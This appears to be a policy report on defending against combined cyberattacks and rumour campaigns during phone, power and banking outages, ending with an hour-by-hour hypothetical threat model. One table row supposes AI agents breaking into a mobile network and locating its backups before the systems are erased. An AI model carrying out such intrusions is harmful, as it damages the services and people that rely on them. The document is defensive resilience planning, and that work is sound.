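Whitney Phillips, who studies online manipulation, advised journalists in 2018 to look for a tipping point, when a story has spread beyond the group that started it. Before that, coverage mostly gives the story a new audience. Officials can use the same test. If 200 people in one neighbourhood chat have read that the water is poisoned, the water company can reply in that chat, but it should reply on local radio if the story is being broadcast there.

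Officials should adjust the test to the kind of rumour. An early public denial of a rumour about water does little harm. Publicity about a bank rumour can start withdrawals, so officials should wait longer before mentioning it and have the central bank's support ready when they do. Rumours that put someone in danger, such as a claim that repair crews are saboteurs, justify a quick public denial even when few people have heard them.

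Officials can also correct a false message without naming its sender. Confirming that a bank did not send a text takes minutes, while proving who did may take months. In February 2022, Ukraine's cyber police denied the false PrivatBank texts the same morning, without waiting to identify the culprit.

Officials can sometimes correct a false message by naming who sent it. In October 2020, voters in Florida and other US states received threatening emails that claimed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The next evening, the heads of US intelligence and the FBI announced on television that Iran was behind them. Recipients could then learn that the Proud Boys had not written the emails, which a simple "ignore this message" would not have told them. But the announcement also publicized the emails nationwide, when relatively few people had received them. Nobody seems to have measured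 whether it reassured more people than it alarmed.

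## Which technical and organisational defences break the loop?

The best-supported defences keep a service or a warning channel working whether an attack or an accident caused the outage, so they are worth having even if combined attacks stay rare. Examples are batteries at phone masts, well-protected backups, portable radios and deposit insurance. Much less evidence supports labels on AI-made pictures or joint teams that handle both cyber and information incidents. Some defences can cause an outage if people use them in a hurry.

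### Alerts that still arrive

Many countries send emergency warnings by cell broadcast, in which each phone mast transmits one message to every phone in range. The mast doesn't have to contact phones one at a time, so network congestion barely delays the warning. When Taiwan slowed its mobile internet for a drill in August 2026, officials said that calls, texts and cell broadcast would keep working, according to *Call for OONI Measurements During Northern Taiwan's Mobile Throttle Drill* (2026).

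Cell broadcast stops working when a whole network fails, because the masts need power and instructions from the operator's central systems. A phone that loses its own network can in principle receive warnings from another operator's masts, but it may not search for those masts. When the Australian operator Optus's network failed for most of a day in November 2023, some of its masts kept transmitting although they could no longer connect calls. Phones stayed attached to them instead of switching to another network, and 2,145 people could not reach the emergency services. Phones could presumably miss warnings in the same way unless the operator switches off the masts that can't connect calls.

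A battery radio works without phones or mains electricity, as long as the broadcaster's transmitters have generators. Spain's public polling institute, CIS, surveyed people within days of the Iberian blackout. According to its *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025), about half already owned a battery radio, 62% listened to the radio that day, and 89% rated what they heard very positively. RedTech's *Radio shines in the blackout* cites broadcasters' own surveys, which found that radio reached 75% more people than on a typical day.

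Radio did not settle the cause of the blackout, though. In the same poll, 27% blamed a deliberate act such as a cyberattack, despite the grid operator's denial. The best test of radio as a defence would be whether radio listeners believed this less often than other people, but the published results don't show that.

Newsrooms can also broadcast mistakes. Maldita.es' *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world* traces a false claim that Portugal's grid operator had blamed a "rare atmospheric phenomenon". Sky News, the BBC and CNN Portugal published the claim within ten minutes of its first known appearance, and CNN Portugal cited an alert from the news agency Reuters. A direct line between the grid operator and the main newsrooms would cost very little and might have stopped the claim.

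### Protecting official accounts

On 9 January 2024 a hacker took over the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account by getting the phone number linked to it moved to another handset, then falsely announced that the regulator had approved bitcoin funds. The account did not have two-factor authentication. The commission's chairman denied the news from his own account about 15 minutes later, so a second official account is a useful backup.

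Physical security keys are probably the best protection against stolen passwords. These small devices work only with the genuine website, so a forged login page can't capture anything useful. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys. Codes sent by text are a poor substitute here because staff wouldn't receive them during a mobile outage and might be unable to log in and post a correction.

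Security keys don't protect a television channel's satellite signal, which the broadcaster has to encrypt or authenticate separately. They also don't stop an authorised employee from sending a false warning by mistake, as happened in Hawaii in 2018.

### Labels on pictures and videos

C2PA, a standard that camera makers, news organisations and AI companies support, attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits to the file. The signature depends on the file's contents, so the check fails if someone alters the file without updating the record. But anyone can remove the whole record, which leaves the file with no label.

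Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway previews of news articles with or without provenance labels. The labels made images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. This is encouraging for honest publishers, but it doesn't show that people became more suspicious of unlabelled fakes.

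Platforms often fail to show the labels. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. Most platforms had improved since an audit the previous October. One reason for the gaps, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, is that platforms check for different kinds of hidden data. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

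Patchy labelling may make unlabelled fakes more believable. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people rated the false headlines without one as more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings. Labels also do nothing about a text-only rumour in a private chat, or a genuine old photograph with a false caption. During an outage, signed files are probably more useful to newsrooms than to the public, because newsrooms have time to check whether a video really came from the water company.

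### Spare capacity and manual control

The Iberian blackout, which cut power in Portugal at 11:33 a.m., allowed a rare comparison of phone operators in the same emergency. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) uses background signal data from phones in Portugal to measure the loss of service. At the worst point, just over 16% of MEO's customers had no service, compared with nearly 30% at NOS, almost 70% at Vodafone and more than 90% at DIGI. Kehoe attributes MEO's result to large batteries at many of its masts.

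The companies differed in other ways too. DIGI's network was new and concentrated in cities, where rooftops have little room for batteries, and its central systems may have failed as well. Still, a gap this large is strong evidence that backup power matters. Backup power also weakens an attacker's false story, because more people can still ask someone they trust.

Customers of a failed network could also use a rival's. Ho and Chen report in *Taiwan’s First Mobile Network Slowdown Drill* that South Korea required operators to set up emergency roaming after earlier outages. Japan launched a similar system in April 2026 and first used it later that month, when a wildfire disrupted one company's service. Roaming normally requires the customer's own operator to confirm the customer's identity, so it may fail if hackers have destroyed that operator's central systems. Japan's system has a mode for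 this situation that carries only emergency calls.

For power stations and waterworks, the main defence is to separate the computers that run the service from everything else. Security agencies from several countries published detailed advice on this in July 2026. Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) gives the example of an invented electricity company that disconnects in five stages:

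1. Stop staff from reaching the control systems from home.
2. Stop staff from reaching them remotely from inside the company's own buildings.
3. Cut all connections between the control systems and the office network.
4. Cut less important links between control systems, including those of other companies.
5. Isolate the most important systems completely.

The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage of its response. This is also a good defence against forged warnings, because an operator who receives an alarming but unconfirmed message can start the first or second stage while checking it, without customers noticing. Without such a plan, the operator may have to choose between ignoring the message and shutting everything down, which the Colonial Pipeline's owner did after a real attack.

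Full isolation is expensive because the company needs separate equipment and enough trained people to do by hand what the connected systems did automatically. According to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, the Australian target is to run essential services for three months while completely disconnected. Isolated systems also miss security updates, and staff have to transfer files on memory sticks, which may carry malware. None of the agencies has published evidence on how well such plans work in a real attack.

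### Bank guarantees, trading halts and full cupboards

Deposit insurance weakens the reason to join a bank run, since insured customers get their money back even if they are last in the queue. The earlier finding that Twitter attention had no clear effect on core deposits is consistent with this. But Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri (2012), who studied a run on an Indian bank, found that insurance was only partly effective. Insurance also doesn't guarantee immediate access to money. A family that can't buy food this evening gains little from a payment next week, so banks also need spare cash in their machines. Guarantees can encourage banks to take more risks, and they require yearly premiums.

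Trading halts give investors time to check a story. US exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, far more than it fell after the false Associated Press tweet. A lower threshold would halt trading during more hoaxes but can frighten people into selling early. In January 2016, China began pausing trading after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors hurried to sell before each halt, the market closed early twice in four days, and regulators dropped the system that week.

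Supplies at home reduce the rush to the shops only if people buy them beforehand. The EU suggests keeping enough for 72 hours, and Sweden suggests enough for a week. In the Spanish poll, 34% said they already had an emergency kit or something similar. Governments should repeat the advice to stock up in quiet periods, so that people are less likely to take it for a secret warning, as some did in November 2026.

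### One team for both halves

A joint team could notice connections that two separate teams would miss. The false texts about PrivatBank's cash machines in February 2022 arrived hours before the flood of traffic. A team that handled both might have treated the texts as a warning and strengthened the bank's defences that morning. But nobody seems to have measured whether joint teams respond faster, and the case for them rests mostly on examples like this.

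The two professions also need a common way to record what happened. ATT&CK, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues hackers' methods, such as destroying data. DISARM catalogues manipulation methods, such as imitating a news outlet. Using both, a team can put the whole attack on one timeline and compare it with other countries' cases. But both catalogues cover what attackers do, not how the public reacts, so the team would have to add call volumes and withdrawals itself to see whether a story was making the outage worse.

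Social media companies need to know whom to believe in a crisis, so a city should arrange contacts and a reporting procedure with them in advance. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can also require the largest platforms, during a serious threat to public security, to assess how their services contribute to the threat and act to reduce the harm, usually for up to three months. That procedure looks too slow for a two-day outage, and it doesn't cover private chats.

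### How Sweden, Taiwan, Ukraine and the EU organise this

Sweden has separate agencies for countering cyberattacks and information operations, and connects them through networks. Its Psychological Defence Agency, founded in 2022, deals with foreign manipulation. Nordic Defence Sector's *Government presents Sweden's first national strategy for psychological defence* lists secure communication with the public among the strategy's four areas. Cyber defence has become more centralised because the signals intelligence agency took over the civil defence agency's cyber work on 1 July, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *The cyber operations have been consolidated at FRA*. The Psychological Defence Agency's *Collaboration strengthens capabilities* describes an election network that brings both sides together with the police and, in 2026, the telecoms regulator. Much the same group would have to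 coordinate during an unexpected phone outage, but at much shorter notice.

Taiwan has invested more visibly in physical backups. Its previous government promised NT$564.5 billion over ten years to strengthen and decentralise the power grid, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan’s Push for Societal Resilience* (2026). The digital ministry, MODA, reports sending 28 vehicle-mounted satellite base stations to disaster areas during a typhoon and floods in July 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Taiwan Tests Backup Communications After Cable Break Near China* (2026) describes how a microwave link took over after an undersea cable to the island of Dongyin broke in April 2026. MODA sometimes addresses rumours in its notices about outages, as it did in an update on cable repairs that urged the public to ignore them.

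Ukraine has the most experience. Its cyber coordination centre and its centre for countering disinformation are both part of the National Security and Defense Council, which should make it easier for them to work together. The hardest test came on 12 December 2023, when hackers destroyed much of the central system of Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers. Emergency roaming did not work for its customers at first, air-raid sirens failed in some places, and people queued for rival companies' SIM cards. Kyivstar took about eight days to restore full service.

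Kyivstar said reports that the hackers had destroyed its computers and servers were fake, but a senior Ukrainian security official later said the hackers had wiped thousands of virtual servers and PCs. Under a February 2026 agreement, Ukraine will share experience like this with Sweden in return for training and exercises (Government of Sweden, *Sweden and Ukraine agree to cooperate on cybersecurity*, 2026).

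The EU can set rules that apply in every member state, including a requirement to be able to send phone warnings. It is weakened by dividing responsibility for platform regulation, cyber crises and foreign manipulation among different bodies. Member states would run the response to an outage, so the EU matters more in preparing for one than in its first hours.

### American cuts to monitoring

The United States has kept much of the technical half of this work but reduced its efforts to counter foreign influence. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), the FBI closed its task force on foreign influence, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, reportedly lost more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections. The Director of National Intelligence scaled back the centre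 that tracked foreign campaigns and moved many of its duties to other offices. Defense One (2025) reports that the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April 2025.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the office's predecessor had "silenced and censored" Americans. Its officials denied this, and Defense One says there is no evidence for it. The general worry is still reasonable, because a government that tracks false stories can be tempted to suppress true ones. An office could reduce that risk by studying who runs a campaign, publishing its methods and letting platforms decide what to remove.

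It is hard to say how much the cuts have weakened the response to an outage. During the American outages of November 2026, the published figures on bots came from a private company that could not identify who ran the bots. A government office might have known more, or might have kept what it knew secret.

### A two-day outage, hour by hour

The threat model below is a stress test, not a forecast. Schwab (2026) takes the same approach to a combined attack on a power grid in *A (Possible) Two-Prongued Kill Chain*, and calls a perfectly synchronised attack fairly unlikely in any single year.

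In this hypothetical example, a region has two mobile networks with equal numbers of customers. At 5 p.m. on a Tuesday, attackers erase the first network's central systems. They then spread a story that hackers shut the network down to empty bank accounts and will attack the second network next. Engineers restore service after 48 hours. The table's last column rates the evidence that each defence would work.

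| Hour | Attackers' step or public reaction | Link | Warning sign | Defence | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days before | AI agents enter the first network and find its backups. | None yet | New administrator accounts, bursts of automated traffic | Backups that the office network can't reach | First operator | Moderate. Bank Sepah needed weeks without backups. |
| 0 | Attackers erase the central systems. | Unanswered questions | Service disappears across the region at once. | Emergency roaming | Both operators | Mixed. It worked in Japan but not at first for Kyivstar. |
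| ½ | The story appears in local chats. | Unanswered questions | Identical wording in unrelated groups | Cell broadcast on the second network, radio bulletins | Civil protection agency, broadcasters | Moderate for reaching people, weak for changing beliefs |
| 1 | Attackers post it from the mayor's account. | Hijacked trusted channel | A login from a new device | Security keys, a second official account | City government | Strong against stolen passwords |
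| 2–4 | Residents rush to call relatives. | Changed public demand | More calls than the extra customers explain | Slow down video to leave room for calls | Second operator | Moderate. Portuguese operators gave priority to calls and texts. |
| 5 | A forged warning reports hackers in the second network. | Needless shutdown | An unfamiliar sender who demands immediate action | Call back on a known number, disconnect in stages | Second operator, cyber agency | Weak. Mostly expert advice. |
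| 16 | Customers queue for cash. | Changed public demand | High withdrawals at several banks | Deposit insurance, extra cash | Banks, central bank | Moderate for insured deposits |
| 24 | Residents stop repair crews as suspected saboteurs. | Endangered responders | Threats naming crews or vehicles | Police escorts, crew details on local radio | Police, first operator | Weak |
| 30 | Fake news reports repeat the story. | Unanswered questions | Copied logos on new websites | Signed originals, agreed contacts at platforms | Broadcasters, platforms | Weak |
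| 44–48 | Phones all try to reconnect. | Changed demand, without a rumour | A surge in registration attempts | Reconnect one district at a time | First operator | Moderate |

Some of these timings come from real cases, including the Iberian blackout. Maldita.es found the first false story 23 minutes after the power failed, and fake reports imitating *The Independent* and France24 appeared the following night. CAAD (2025), a coalition of climate groups, found that much of the most popular early content was accurate, and that false claims became more prominent over the next few hours, when there was still no full explanation. So even after a false story appears, officials may have an hour or two before it spreads widely.

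The last row is based on a failure at the Japanese operator KDDI in July 2022. A maintenance error led customers' phones to flood the network with registration attempts, regardless of what anyone believed, and the congestion helped extend the outage to about 61 hours.

The most dangerous period is probably between the second and sixth hours. If the second network fails too, the story will seem to have come true, and officials will lose their remaining way to send phone alerts. Suppose each network normally uses 60% of its capacity in the evening. With everyone on the second network, demand would reach 120% of capacity, and many calls would fail even without a rumour. If slowing down video halved total traffic, demand would fall to 60%. Even if the rumour then raised demand by half, to 90%, the network would cope.

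Tired staff may become the main weakness on the second day. Skinner describes a 2022 CISA report that warned of confusion and lost forensic evidence in the first 48 hours of a cyber incident, and of exhausted personnel if the incident continues. A city should therefore send some of its best people home on the first evening. It should also make one person responsible for comparing the spread of the story with call volumes and bank withdrawals, because otherwise none of the owners in the table would see all three.

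### What exercises have found

Most countries only simulate network failures in their exercises. South Korean officials told Ho and Chen that they had never restricted the public's mobile data for an exercise, and that doing so would disrupt daily life and industry. In Sweden's Telö 24 exercise, about 190 experts practised repairing simulated damage. In Singapore, by contrast, organisations put some non-essential apps into maintenance mode for an hour.

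Taiwan went much further on 10 and 13 August 2026, when operators slowed mobile data for 30 minutes each day across parts of the island, 14 cities and counties in all. Michigan Public's *Taiwan briefly slows its mobile internet to text-only speed* (2026) gives the limit as 256 kilobits per second, enough for text but little else. Athena Tong, a researcher whom Ho and Chen interviewed, argues that only a live test can show how millions of people behave, since they may all refresh pages or redial at once. People who have been through a test slowdown may also be less likely to believe during a real one that the government has collapsed.

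That last idea is plausible, but the drill didn't test it. Researchers could have tested it by comparing rumours in the slowed areas with those in the rest of Taiwan during the same half hour. Even this comparison would have underestimated the danger, because the government had announced the drill weeks earlier, so people knew the cause.

The drill's clearest lessons come from what it left out. *Taiwan's internet blackout drill tests cyberattack readiness* (Yip, 2026) reports that the public felt little urgency and that the south and east, which have important military and industrial sites, did not take part. Ho and Chen add that the drill also left out long disruptions, the outlying islands and live tests of satellite backups. They do not name any service that the slowdown broke.

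Exercises often cover only the cyberattack or only the information operation in a combined attack. Taiwanese fact-checkers practised a joint emergency response using rumours about hantavirus, including a claim that half the rats in a Taipei district carried it (Taiwan FactCheck Center's *When Rumors Spread Before the Holidays*). The virus had been found in two of four rats caught near one patient. The fact-checkers practised correcting a rumour, but not doing so with their phones down. Locked Shields, run by NATO's cyber defence centre, is more complete because teams defend computer networks while also answering journalists. However, it is set in an invented country and involves no real public.

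A city can test much of the hour-by-hour model cheaply. Staff can try to log in to official accounts with their phones switched off, or to find the water company's emergency number on paper. An organiser can send the second operator a forged warning and time how long the operator takes to check it. Tests of disconnection should be broader. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to isolate all their vital systems together periodically, because testing one alone may miss something the others depend on. CISA has begun assessing American operators' ability to work in isolation, but the programme is only a pilot, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

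### When a defence causes the outage

Hurried repairs can cause outages even when no attack succeeds. US officials told Congress that routine maintenance and security updates had caused the outages of November 2026 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). One outage took down the National Security Agency's classified communications network, and the Director of National Intelligence linked it to work on flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used for websites (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed*).

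An attacker could exploit this by announcing a frightening but fake software flaw. Companies that rushed to install a fix or switch off the program might cause their own outages. They can limit the damage by trying each update on a few machines first, but when the flaw is real, that delay gives attackers longer to use it. This is one reason to prepare for failures in general. During the November outages, CISA's acting director said that systems should withstand a bad update as well as an attack (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

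Shutting down the internet to stop a rumour is usually much worse, because it cuts off corrections along with the false story, raises new questions that go unanswered, and stops payments and emergency messages. It also gives people a good reason to distrust what the government says next. Governments sometimes use "tests" to prepare for political censorship. The digital rights group Access Now gave Ho and Chen examples from Belarus, Russia and Guinea. Access Now did not count Taiwan's drill as a shutdown, because it was short and the government had explained it in advance.

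If a damaged network can't carry everything, it is better to slow video and protect calls, texts and alerts. Before a crisis, the government should publish the rules for sharing the remaining capacity. Otherwise, people whose phones slow down while an official's still works will have a real grievance that someone can use to spread the next rumour.
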